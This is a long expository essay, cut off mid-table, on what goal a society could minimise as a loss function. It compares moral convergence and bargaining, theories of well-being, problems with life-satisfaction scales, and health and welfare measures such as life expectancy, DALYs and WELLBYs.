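MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would lead people to agree. They start from an earlier essay's conclusion that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. One way to reach such a future would be for most people with power to form the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They would have to be motivated to do whatever is best, which excludes someone who would keep fighting poverty just as before after learning that something else mattered more.

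People with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but they can do so for different reasons because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks well-being consists in pleasure, wants people to be healthy because illness hurts, while someone who thinks it consists in satisfied preferences wants this because illness gets in the way of people's plans. Neither values health for itself. Maritain reported the same kind of agreement on human rights, which lasted only as long as nobody asked for the reasons behind it.

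The hedonist and the preference theorist may agree less as people get better at producing what they want. Suppose that each of the first six units of money spent on health is worth 3 to both of them, and that any more spent on health is worth nothing. A unit spent on pleasure is worth 2 to the hedonist and nothing to the preference theorist, and these values are reversed for a unit spent on satisfying preferences. They then agree on how to spend all of a six-unit budget, but only a tenth of a sixty-unit budget. In the Forethought essay, the hedonist's ideal life might eventually become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

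Some of today's moral agreement is also the result of pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so those who started with similar views may still be close but diverge as they reflect more.

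MacAskill and Moorhouse are also unpersuaded by the argument from moral progress. People with modern values will think that history has moved in the right direction. Much of the progress also came from groups that could protest and organise for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can't do that, and neither can people who don't yet exist.

Advanced AI could correct factual and logical errors, but people might ask it only to help them get what they already want. Great wealth could leave people more to spend on others once they had satisfied their own wants. But today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the roughly $800 billion that their $16 trillion would earn at a 5 per cent return.

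MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargaining. A collector can buy most of the Roman coins that show Julius Caesar with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Groups with different moral views could trade in a similar way. If most people wanted a familiar sort of utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

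Sometimes the two sides can even share the same resources. The essay's example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which would suit people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. Bliss and wisdom are close to well-being and truth, and in such a society people wouldn't have to agree on which matters more.

Bargaining has limits too. Two people who each want everyone to worship a different god have little to trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them in order to extort resources from someone who does. If power is concentrated among a few people, the bargain may include no one who holds the best view, and under majority rule the majority may ban what a minority values most. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the procedure is a market, a vote or a "moral parliament" of rival views. MacAskill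 once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent, which is a personal judgement and not a calculation from data.

The case against convergence depends heavily on the assumption that few futures would be nearly as good as the best. If many would be, moral disagreement matters less. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that people might keep agreeing until the world is very different from today's. Health and knowledge could then serve as shared aims for a long time, but anyone who keeps minimising a loss function will eventually pass the point where the agreement ends.

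### Discovered, constructed or chosen

Whether humanity could be wrong about its goal depends on what makes a goal the right one. Moral realists hold that there are facts about what is good that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, humanity has to discover its goal, and a loss function that everyone supports could still be wrong, just as everyone could be wrong about the age of the Earth. A society that took this possibility seriously would keep its loss function open to revision.

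MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view will strike most people as strange, perhaps even alien. People may avoid learning it if moral beliefs motivate by themselves, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity, or may learn it and do nothing if they don't. If humans, aliens and AIs all reached the same view from very different starting points, that would be a sign that realism is true, but nobody can run that test yet.

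Constructivists think the right goal is whatever a suitable procedure would produce, and that there is no independent fact about the goal for the procedure to discover. People could still be wrong about the goal if they ran the procedure badly or misjudged its result, but the result of running it correctly could not be wrong. Coherent extrapolated volition looks like such a procedure, but Yudkowsky denies that it has any moral authority and says he would have no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with the result.

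The difficulty is choosing the procedure, which means deciding how much weight to give first intuitions against simplicity, and how far reflection may take people from their present views. In the Forethought essay's example, two people who both end up as classical utilitarians, aiming at the greatest total of pleasure over pain, could still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If one procedure is objectively correct, the constructivist has accepted a fact much like the realist's. If none is, people with different procedures can reach different goals without anyone making an error.

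The remaining possibility is that people choose the goal. Yudkowsky doubts that a grand unifying theory of morality exists, so he thinks people will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". They could then misjudge the consequences, choose conflicting aims, or regret their choice, but there would be no fact about which goal was right for them to get wrong. Humanity also has no procedure for making such a choice. Until it has one, governments or other powerful bodies would in practice choose on its behalf, and people who rejected the goal would not be making a mistake.

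## What collective well-being could mean

Whoever chooses collective well-being as a goal has to decide what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Philosophers give three main answers: pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of goods. The choice matters because the three answers can rank the same person's options differently.

### Pleasure, desires and lists

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Their best argument is that it is hard to see how anything could be good for someone if it never affected how their life felt. The philosopher Roger Crisp describes a hard case for this view, in which a soul can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, and the life of an oyster, which has only the faintest pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If a year as Haydn contains 100 units of pleasure and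 a year as the oyster contains 1, the oyster's life contains more pleasure in total once it lasts longer than 7,700 years, yet most people would still choose Haydn. Robert Nozick's better-known objection, based on a hypothetical machine that gives people a pleasant but illusory life, depends on truth having value.

Desire theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This makes each person the authority on their own good, so a hermit and a socialite can both live well. Derek Parfit poses a hard case in which a stranger on a train tells you about her illness. You strongly want her to recover, and years later she does, but you never hear of it. Your desire is satisfied, though your life doesn't seem to have gone any better. Desire theorists often reply that only desires about one's own life count, but it is unclear whether a parent's hopes for a child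 would qualify.

Objective-list theorists think some things, usually including knowledge, friendship, health and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. This explains why parents hope their children will understand the world and have real friends, and not merely feel content. The theory is harder to accept for a surgeon who has everything on the list but feels nothing for any of it, and would rather have been a gardener. It would be strange to tell her that her life is going very well for her. The theory also creates a problem for the proposal to minimise a loss covering both well-being and truth, because the loss would count knowledge twice if knowledge is part of well-being.

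Suppose Leena is choosing a career. She would enjoy running the family shop. She most wants to act, though she would often be anxious and out of work. Medicine would bring her the most knowledge and achievement, but she has little desire to be a doctor and would not much enjoy it. Her losses, from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), might be:

| Career | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
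| Shopkeeper | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Actor | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Doctor | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The hedonist would recommend the shop, the desire theorist would recommend acting, and the list theorist medicine, even if all three agreed on every fact about Leena. Averaging the columns would also require deciding how much pleasure is worth one satisfied desire.

Happiness and choice do come apart in practice. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues found in 2012 that maximising happiness explained people's choices in only 80 per cent of cases, according to Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*

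### Desires that adapt to hardship

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to fit their limited options. If only satisfied desires count toward well-being, the fox loses nothing by being unable to reach the grapes. A government whose loss function measured unmet desires could lower its loss by getting poor people to want less.

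The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live in lasting deprivation often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they cannot have. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so low expectations are a likelier explanation than good health. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at an Indian kiln for decades. She earned less than the men and did not protest, because she took this to be how things were.

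These cases count against hedonism too, since people's feelings can adapt as well as their desires. A desire theorist can reply that what counts is what Jayamma would want if she knew what else was possible, much as Yudkowsky would extrapolate people's wishes. But adapting is sometimes reasonable. A painter who loses her sight may come to love music, and few people would say that her new desire doesn't count. Elster would ask whether she changed her desires deliberately, but she might have come to love music without deciding to. To explain why Jayamma's contentment hides a loss and the painter's doesn't, we seem to need a view of what is good for people that doesn't depend on their desires, which is a strong argument for lists.

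The usual objection to lists is that they are paternalistic, because whoever writes the list could overrule people about their own lives. Nussbaum replies that governments should secure opportunities, which she calls capabilities, and leave people free not to use them. Someone with enough food may still choose to fast. This removes much of the paternalism, though someone must still decide which opportunities to fund, and people might have preferred to spend the money on something else. Her approach also makes well-being harder to measure, because a fasting monk and a famine victim may eat the same amount, and a loss function that counted calories would treat them alike.

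### Whether groups have goods of their own

Bentham thought a community's interest was the sum of its members' interests. On that view, collective well-being is individual well-being combined by some rule. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP disagrees. *Counting What Counts* (2026), its response to the Pact for the Future's call for measures beyond GDP, describes well-being as "not only an individual condition but also a collective one". The group argues that safety, inclusion, opportunity and resilience depend on relationships, trust and cooperation, and that "a simple aggregation of individual experiences" cannot capture them.

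This is right as a claim about measurement. Imagine two towns, each with equal numbers of Catholics and Protestants, where every resident trusts about half of the others. In one town, trust has nothing to do with religion. In the other, Catholics trust only Catholics and Protestants trust only Protestants. Average trust is the same in both, but the divided town is more likely to break down in a dispute over water. The pattern of trust is a fact about the town that averaging the residents' answers misses.

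It doesn't follow that cohesion is good apart from what it does for people. A feud in the divided town would harm its residents through violence and fear, and would keep some couples from marrying. An individualist can count all these harms, as long as she includes future people and increased risks of harm. The experts' other examples can be explained the same way. Safety matters because it spares people injury and fear, and inclusion matters to those who would otherwise be left out. Opportunity concerns what each person can do. Resilience matters because people would lose less in the next drought or epidemic.

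The experts' dashboard of 31 indicators measures trust and loneliness by counting individuals. It includes the share of people who say most people can be trusted and the share who felt lonely for much of the previous day, and these figures would not distinguish between the two towns.

A dying language is a harder case for the individualist. Suppose a small community's language disappears and the speakers' descendants live equally good lives speaking another. If nobody is worse off, the individualist has to say that collective well-being has not fallen. The philosopher Charles Taylor has argued that some goods, such as a culture, are irreducibly social, so their value is more than what individuals get from them.

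Adding a separate term for such goods has a cost. Suppose the loss is

L = −(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) − κC,

where each *w* is one person's well-being, C is the society's cohesion, and κ is the weight on cohesion. In a country of a million people with κ = 100,000, one more point of cohesion makes up for a total loss of well-being of up to 100,000. The function would therefore approve a policy that raised cohesion by one point and made every single person worse off by 0.05. A smaller κ shrinks the sacrifice but doesn't rule it out. It is hard to call such a policy an improvement in collective well-being, which is a good reason to count cohesion only through its effects on people. Governments would still need to track it, because a decline in trust may be visible before the harm is.

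### The ladder from 0 to 10

The psychologist Hadley Cantril devised a question that many surveys still use. Respondents imagine a ladder, usually numbered from 0 to 10, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say which step they are on. Other surveys ask how satisfied people are with their lives. Prati and Senik report that 85 per cent of the OECD countries with a national well-being framework use life satisfaction, and that the UK government encourages officials to appraise policies by their effect on life satisfaction.

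Of the three theories, the ladder is closest to a desire theory because people use it to judge their lives by their own standards, though the match isn't exact. It shares that theory's weakness when those standards have adapted to people's circumstances. A hedonist would rather ask people how they felt, and a list theorist would check their health and education.

Some measures of well-being can also improve while others worsen in the same country. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (September 2026) showed that a smaller share of people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier, during the pandemic. But self-reported health had worsened, and the share of young people not in education, employment or training had risen.

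Economists had largely given up comparing people's feelings by the mid-twentieth century but returned to the subject in the 1970s, according to the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation. Averaging ladder answers requires strong assumptions. The answers must track how well people's lives are going, and a 6 must mean the same thing for different people and in different years. The steps must also be equally far apart, so that moving from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as moving from 7 to 8.

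Suppose everyone in one country answers 6, while in another country half answer 3 and half answer 8. The first country has the higher average, 6 compared with 5.5. But if the steps near the top of the scale represent larger differences in well-being than the steps below them, an 8 might represent a well-being of 10, while 3 and 6 are accurate. The second country's average well-being would then be 6.5, higher than the first country's, with the same answers.

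### Bond and Lang's reversals

The economists Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed that this problem affects almost any comparison of average happiness. Suppose people in two groups say whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Without further assumptions, group A is certain to have the higher average only if three conditions hold:

- Nobody in A is "not too happy".
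- Nobody in B is "very happy".
- The share of A that is "very happy" is at least as large as the share of B that is "pretty happy".

Real groups almost never meet these conditions. Researchers therefore often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. Even then, the ranking survives every rescaling only if the two curves are equally wide. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.4. We can replace each happiness level *h* with e^(*ch*), which keeps all the levels in order but stretches the top of the scale. A group with mean μ and variance σ² then has an average of

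exp(*c*μ + ½*c*²σ²).

The two groups tie when *c* = 2(1 − 0.8) / (1.4 − 1) = 1, and group B is ahead for any larger *c*. If the more varied group starts out ahead, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the order instead.

In an online appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied such rescalings to 59 countries in the World Values Survey, which asks people how happy they are on a four-point scale. From the same answers, Nigeria ranks first if the top of the scale is stretched until happiness is, on average, as unequal as wealth in the United States, and last if the bottom is stretched to the same degree. Sweden ranks 24th in the first case and 5th in the second. Nigeria moves so far because its answers imply that happiness varies widely there, so stretching the top gives more weight to its happiest people, and stretching the bottom to its unhappiest.

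Rescaling also changes the weights that a loss function would need. Using European data, Bond and Lang found that if life satisfaction follows a bell curve, a one-point rise in unemployment lowers its average as much as a 1.73-point rise in inflation. If the top of the scale is stretched mildly, one-point rises in each lower average satisfaction equally. If it is stretched until satisfaction is as skewed as wealth, higher unemployment appears to raise average satisfaction, though the evidence for that estimate is weak. Bond and Lang point out that stretching the bottom of the scale is equivalent to giving more weight to the least happy people. Choosing a scale therefore involves an ethical choice about how much the worst-off count.

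### Whether people use the scale evenly

Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, replied that reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it almost evenly. In an older experiment by Bernard van Praag and colleagues, people matched ages to labels from "young" to "old". They divided the lifespan into five equal intervals of 15 years without being told to make them equal.

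*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) reports the most systematic test so far. In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the US and UK how satisfied they were with their lives, then had them set sliders to show how far apart they had taken the steps on the answer scale to be. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. Unevenness was scored from 0, for equal steps, to 1, where a single step covers the whole scale. The average was 0.17 after excluding people who failed basic checks and correcting for low effort. Other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. About 36 per cent of those who passed the checks said they had meant the steps to be equal.

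They then reanalysed 73 published papers containing over 28,000 estimates of how factors such as income or marriage relate to well-being. Some rescaling could reverse the direction of about 60 per cent of these estimates, but only about 25 per cent could be reversed by rescalings no more uneven than the average respondent's. Hardly any of the statistically significant estimates that the papers' conclusions relied on could be reversed this way. Bond and Lang are therefore right that reversals are possible, but reversals of most well-supported findings look implausible.

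The relative sizes of effects are much less secure. Even modest unevenness substantially changed estimates of how much income would make up for being unemployed. A loss function needs these ratios as its weights. Surveys can usually show that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but they are a poor guide to how much a society should give up to reduce it. The slider results also come only from two rich countries, so they can't show whether Nigeria ranks above Sweden.

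Even if everyone spaces the steps equally, one person's 6 may be another person's 7. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. The workers still used the scales in substantially different ways, and the differences were related to their demographics. One group could therefore have a higher average than another because its members grade more generously, rather than because their lives are better. Some people also round to a few prominent numbers, such as 5 or 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who rounds, and that this rounding has led researchers to underestimate how much income matters to life satisfaction.

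### Whether the ladder moves over time

Average reported life satisfaction in many rich countries has barely changed over decades of economic growth, a pattern known as the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people get used to being richer and are no more satisfied than before. Prati and Senik explore the possibility that people are more satisfied but rate their lives by a higher standard, because the best life they can imagine has improved.

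They look for such changes by asking people to rate their past on today's ladder. Suppose Tom answered 6 five years ago and answers 6 again today, but now says he was at 5 back then. If he remembers correctly, the old 6 equals a 5 on his present ladder, and his life has improved by a step that the two original answers don't show. Prati and Senik applied this correction to US surveys from 1959 to 2008, allowing for errors of memory. The corrected series rises substantially, more or less in parallel with GDP per head, depending on how they assume the scale has changed.

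The correction matters even more in a crisis. Ukrainians gave the same average answer in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion, as they had in 2018. A loss function based on the raw answers would have shown no overall harm from the war, but the corrected index shows a large fall in satisfaction.

The weak point is memory, because Prati had found in earlier work that people tend to understate their past happiness and that happy people exaggerate how much their lives have improved. Tom may have forgotten how content he was. Prati and Senik acknowledge that people who get used to prosperity and people who start grading more strictly can give identical answers, and that no study has definitively separated the two explanations. The same difficulty applies to Sen's widows, who may have felt well or may only have expected little.

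Lang would rather go beyond GDP by using indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Longevity at least doesn't depend on how people interpret a survey's ladder scale, although people who live long can still be miserable.

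## Life expectancy as a stand-in for well-being

Some people would judge how well a society is doing by how long its members live. The usual measure is period life expectancy, which Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2026) defines as the average number of years a newborn would live if the current year's death rates at each age stayed the same throughout its life.

### How demographers calculate it

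Demographers take one year's death rate at each age and apply these rates to an imaginary group of newborns. Some die before their first birthday, some of the rest die before their second, and so on until nobody is left. If S(*a*) is the share still alive at age *a*, life expectancy at birth is roughly

*e* = S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + …

because everyone who reaches a birthday has lived one more year.

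Suppose 10 per cent of a population die at birth and the other 90 per cent die at 70. S(*a*) is then 0.9 at every age up to 70, so life expectancy is 70 × 0.9 = 63 years, although nobody dies at 63. If doctors halve the infant deaths, 95 per cent reach 70 and life expectancy rises to 66.5. It would also rise to 66.5 if infant deaths stayed the same but every survivor lived about 3.9 years longer. Life expectancy therefore doesn't distinguish between a twentieth of all newborns gaining 70 years each and nine people in ten gaining a few more years of old age.

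For the same reason, a low life expectancy in the past doesn't mean adults died young. It was often under 30, but for most of human history about half of all children died before age 15, according to Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026). If half a population died at an average age of 3 and the other half at 55, life expectancy would be 29.

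Period life expectancy also doesn't predict how long people born in a given year will live. WHO's estimate for the world fell to 71.5 years in 2021 and recovered to 73.3 by 2023, according to The New Indian Express' *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag* (2026). Euronews' *Global life expectancy returns to pre-pandemic levels but major health challenges remain* (2025) said people born in 2021 could expect to live to 71.7. That would be right only if they faced the death rates of that pandemic year at every age. Their actual average lifespan depends on death rates over the next century, which nobody knows yet.

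### The case for the proxy

A death is a definite event, so counting deaths avoids the problem of whether one person's 6 on a ladder is another person's 7. Most governments record deaths, and many began long before anyone ran happiness surveys.

The records have large gaps, however. About 61 million people died in 2023, but governments reported a cause of death to WHO for only around 21 million of them, according to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026). Calculating life expectancy requires ages, not causes, but in the very poorest countries statisticians have had to infer adult death rates from child death rates. Estimates therefore differ. Euronews reported a global life expectancy of 73.8 years for 2023, half a year above WHO's estimate.

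Records of extreme old age are particularly unreliable. The researcher Saul Newman has argued that many reported cases of people living past 110 are clerical errors or pension fraud. Part of his evidence is that the number of such cases in American states fell sharply after the states introduced birth certificates. Researchers who study regions famous for long lives dispute some of his conclusions. Such errors in age matter a great deal in research on extreme old age but have little effect on life expectancy. If one person in a thousand was recorded as dying at 105 but died at 80, the average would be too high by 0.025 years, or about nine days. Failing to count the deaths of one newborn in a hundred, in a country where everyone else lives to 70, would raise the average by about eight months.

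Life expectancy also goes up with income. The demographer Samuel Preston plotted one against the other in 1975, and the resulting Preston curve rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. He also found that the curve had moved upwards since the 1930s, so life expectancy was higher than it had been in equally rich countries a generation earlier. He attributed most of the gains to causes other than income, such as better public health.

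*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) includes data for 13 countries that show the same pattern. Life expectancy was 50 in Malawi, where income per person was about 1 per cent of the American level. It was 72 in China, where income was 10 per cent of that level, and 77 in the United States. Across the 13 countries, the correlation between life expectancy and the logarithm of income is about 0.9. People in countries with higher life expectancy also tend to report higher life satisfaction, but both are also correlated with income, so this doesn't show that living longer makes people more satisfied.

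*Life Expectancy*, a 2025 post on the blog Axio, proposes life expectancy as the single measure of a civilisation's progress. It argues that no country can keep raising life expectancy without better food, medicine, education, technology and institutions, and that war, pandemics, oppression and corruption all lower it. A single number is also simpler to follow than many indicators. *Near Future Optimism* (2025), by the same blogger, puts the chance that life expectancy will rise over 25 years at 75 per cent, a forecast that is easier to check than one about "progress" in general.

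The argument works best for poor countries over long periods. It is weaker over shorter periods, because foreign donors can cut child deaths with vaccines and mosquito nets while a country's courts and schools stay as bad as they were. The blogger would presumably reply that such gains won't last without better institutions, which may often be true. Even so, life expectancy can be misleading for as long as the aid continues.

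### What an average lifespan omits

Life expectancy counts a year in severe pain the same as a year in good health. *Global life expectancy nears pre-pandemic level, but healthy years lag behind* (News, 2026) cites WHO estimates that between 2019 and 2023, the rate of healthy life lost to depression rose by about 20 per cent and the rate lost to anxiety by nearly 45 per cent. Over the same period, global life expectancy barely changed, going from 73.4 to 73.3 years.

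An average also hides how unequal lifespans are. Life expectancy is 70 both in a society where everyone dies at 70 and in one where half die at 40 and half at 100. Most people would prefer one of these societies to the other.

Life expectancy also doesn't depend on how many people exist. If everyone stopped having children tomorrow, death rates could keep falling and life expectancy could keep rising until the last few people died.

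Life expectancy reflects freedom only as far as freedom affects survival, so a government that took life expectancy as its only goal would have a reason to ban mountaineering. In Jones and Klenow's figures, life expectancy was 71.7 years in China in 2004 and 62.8 in India at about the same time, although India had competitive elections and a much freer press. China's greater wealth explains part of the difference, but the comparison makes it hard to infer from long lives that people are free. The Axio post accepts that life expectancy doesn't measure freedom directly, but argues that long lives imply a good deal of personal autonomy.

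Life expectancy also reflects truth only where false beliefs affect how long people live. A false belief about vaccines can shorten lives, but a false belief about a country's history usually doesn't, so a government could censor its historians without changing life expectancy. This is more worrying once governments make life expectancy a target, because optimising a proxy can reduce the things it omits.

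Life expectancy may also become a less informative proxy as societies succeed. In the population where 10 per cent die at birth, preventing every infant death would raise life expectancy to 70, and after that it could rise only if old people lived longer. If human lifespans have a natural limit, life expectancy will eventually stop rising, even if lives keep improving in other ways.

### Healthy life expectancy and QALYs

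Healthy life expectancy, which the UN's Beyond GDP experts include in their dashboard, adjusts for illness by counting only part of each year spent in poor health. If *h*(*a*) is the average health of people at age *a*, from 0 to 1, then

healthy life expectancy = S(1)*h*(1) + S(2)*h*(2) + S(3)*h*(3) + …

Suppose those who live to 70 in the earlier example spend their last ten years at a health level of 0.6. Each then has 66 healthy years, and healthy life expectancy is 0.9 × 66 = 59.4, compared with a life expectancy of 63.

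Global healthy life expectancy was 62.8 years in 2023, still 0.4 years below its 2019 level, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). The gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy widened from 10.2 years to 10.5.

Someone has to decide that a year with a given illness is worth, say, 0.6 of a healthy one. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, the unit that Britain's National Health Service uses, also depends on this judgement. A person's QALYs are the sum of these values over the years they live, so two years at 0.5 make one QALY. Researchers get the values by asking members of the public about hypothetical trade-offs. If people think ten years with an illness would be as good as seven healthy years, a year with the illness counts as 0.7.

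The answers may not match the experience of people who have the illness. Plant, McGuire and Dupret, of the Happier Lives Institute, cite a study of elderly Swedes in which 1.8 per cent had conditions with a negative QALY score, meaning worse than being dead. Yet 45 per cent of them said they were happy or fairly happy. A health service that relied on the scores would count keeping these people alive as a loss.

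### DALYs and extinction

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures health lost instead of health gained. Lower is better, so a total of DALYs is already a loss function. For a population,

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability.

Campbell (2025), in *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions*, explains how researchers calculate each part. To find the years of life lost, they subtract each person's age at death from an ideal lifespan, which was 86.6 years in the 2015 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study. A newborn's death adds 86.6 DALYs, and a 20-year-old's adds 66.6. For disability, they multiply the years lived with a condition by its weight, from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. Tuberculosis had a weight of 0.331 in the 2010 edition, or 0.399 if the patient also had HIV, so ten years with both add 3.99 DALYs. No condition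 can score worse than death, which biases spending towards extending lives.

Campbell asks why anyone should want to minimise this total. The reason can't always be that averting a DALY makes a particular person healthier than they would otherwise have been, because that doesn't fit the advice to delay pregnancy during the Zika epidemic of 2015–16. Zika in pregnancy can cause microcephaly, which leaves a child with an underdeveloped brain. A couple who waited would have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so the delay would avert DALYs without improving any particular child's health.

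Another answer is that DALYs measure how far the world is from an ideal in which everyone lives a long life without disability. This solves the Zika problem because, on this view, it doesn't matter which people exist. But it also means that adding a fairly healthy person makes the world worse. In Campbell's example, treating a couple's infertility averts 5 DALYs for them. If they then have a child who lives in good health to 80, the child falls 6.6 years short of the ideal, so the treatment adds a net 1.6 DALYs.

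On a larger scale, the same reasoning can favour human extinction. If extinction today took 50 years of life from each of 8.3 billion people, the loss would be 415 billion DALYs. If humanity survived instead, with 130 million births a year and each person dying 13 years short of the ideal, people born from now on would add about 1.7 billion DALYs a year, and their total would exceed the loss from extinction after roughly 250 years. Counting disabilities would shorten that period. This conclusion follows from minimising a total of shortfalls, though almost nobody would accept it as a reason to prefer extinction.

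Campbell thinks only one of the justifications he considers has sensible implications for extinction. Under it, health policy should maximise the number of healthy years that people live, whoever they are, so extinction is a disaster because it prevents so many of those years. But a government could also do well by this standard just by increasing the population, and many people want to make people healthy but don't think it important to create more healthy people. Campbell doesn't expect to find a justification without some counterintuitive result. A loss function based on DALYs would need one of these justifications, and there are no medical grounds for choosing between them.

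### WELLBYs and the neutral point

The measures so far concern health, so they can't directly count the benefit of an interesting job or the harm of grief. A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Someone whose life satisfaction rises by a point for two years gains two WELLBYs. Researchers can use the unit to compare very different benefits, but it has the same problems as the survey answers it is based on.

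Extending a life requires one more assumption, the neutral point, which is the level of well-being at which living is neither good nor bad for the person. If someone at level *w* lives *t* more years and the neutral point is *n*, the gain is

(*w* − *n*) × *t*.

For Bob, who rates his life at 6, one more year is worth six WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, but only one if it is 5. The neutral point doesn't affect the value of raising his satisfaction while he is alive.

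Researchers have very little evidence on where the neutral point lies, meaning the level of life satisfaction below which a person would be better off not living. On a scale from 0 to 10, setting it at 0 implies that nobody has a bad life, however miserable they are. Setting it at 5 implies that the average Rwandan, who reports a life satisfaction of about 3, would be better off not living, which is hard to believe. Plant and colleagues found only small surveys on the question. 75 people in the UK put the point at about 2, and 70 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya put it at 0.56. In preliminary results, 600 people in the US, Brazil and China put it at 25 on a scale from 0 to 100.

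Plant and colleagues show how much depends on this by comparing two charities, using estimates from about 2022. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes mosquito nets, and StrongMinds treats depression with group therapy. Plant and colleagues estimated that the therapy produces 77 WELLBYs per $1,000. For the nets, they assumed that every $3,000 prevents one death, and that the person saved is 20 on average and would live to 70 with a life satisfaction of 4.95. If the neutral point is 0, each life saved is worth 4.95 × 50, or about 247 WELLBYs, which is about 83 per $1,000. Adding the benefits of less grief and higher incomes brings the total to about 90, so at this neutral point the nets do more good than the therapy.

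With a neutral point of 2, the same calculation gives about 56 WELLBYs per $1,000, and the therapy does more good. The ranking reverses at a neutral point of roughly 0.7. At 5, saving a life counts as slightly harmful, and the therapy comes out more than ten times better. These estimates are too old to guide a donor today, but the formula would be just as sensitive to the neutral point with newer ones.

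### How bad death is at different ages

The mosquito net calculation also assumes that a death is bad in proportion to the well-being the person loses by it, a view philosophers call deprivationism. On this view, a newborn's death is the worst, since a newborn has the most years to lose. The view also requires a sharp line, at birth or some other moment, before which ending a life is not bad at all.

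Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account avoids such a line. On this account, a death is less bad for someone who has only weak psychological connections to their future self, as infants do. The loss becomes

(*w* − *n*) × years lost × discount,

where the discount depends on the age at death. Suppose a child of 5 would have lived 65 more years, each worth one unit. If people become fully connected to their future selves at 5, the loss is 65 units. If that happens at 15 the loss is 21, and at 25 it is only 12. The account has an awkward consequence for a pregnant woman who could take a drug that would treat her illness but cause severe birth defects. The foetus has only a weak interest in its own future, so she would do little or no wrong by taking the drug.

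Epicureans hold that death isn't bad for the person who dies, because nothing can be bad for someone who doesn't exist. Few people fully accept this view, but if it is right, the nets' only benefits are the grief they prevent and the income they add, or about 7 WELLBYs per $1,000.

Using life expectancy to measure well-being already assumes something like deprivationism, because a lost year counts the same at any age. Either halving the infant deaths or adding 3.9 years to each survivor's life raised life expectancy to 66.5. On the time-relative interest account, adding years to the survivors' lives would be much better than halving the infant deaths, because a death at birth counts for little. An Epicurean would say that neither change matters to the people whose lives it extends. Health researchers have changed their minds about which deaths are worst. In earlier editions of the Global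 Burden of Disease study, the death of a 10-year-old counted as the worst, but in editions from 2010 onwards an infant's death counted as worse, while stillbirths still counted for nothing.

### Jones and Klenow's welfare measure

Jones and Klenow combine life expectancy with consumption, leisure and inequality in a single measure. They imagine someone who will live the life of a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or die young. The measure is the share of American consumption at which life as a random American would be as good as life as a random person in that country.

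In a simplified version, the value of a life in a country is

*e* × (*u* + log *c* + *v* − ½*σ*²),

where *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *v* is the value of leisure, *σ*² is the variance of the logarithm of consumption, and *u* is a constant that sets how much it is worth to be alive. The logarithm means that doubling a poor person's consumption adds as much as doubling a rich person's. Inequality lowers the value because extra consumption helps the rich less than losing the same amount hurts the poor. Unequal lifespans make no difference in this version, because only their average appears in it.

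These are some of the main results, from household surveys and death rates mostly in the mid-2000s. The South African survey is from 1993.

| Country | Life expectancy | Income per person (US = 100) | Welfare (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.4 | 100 | 100 |
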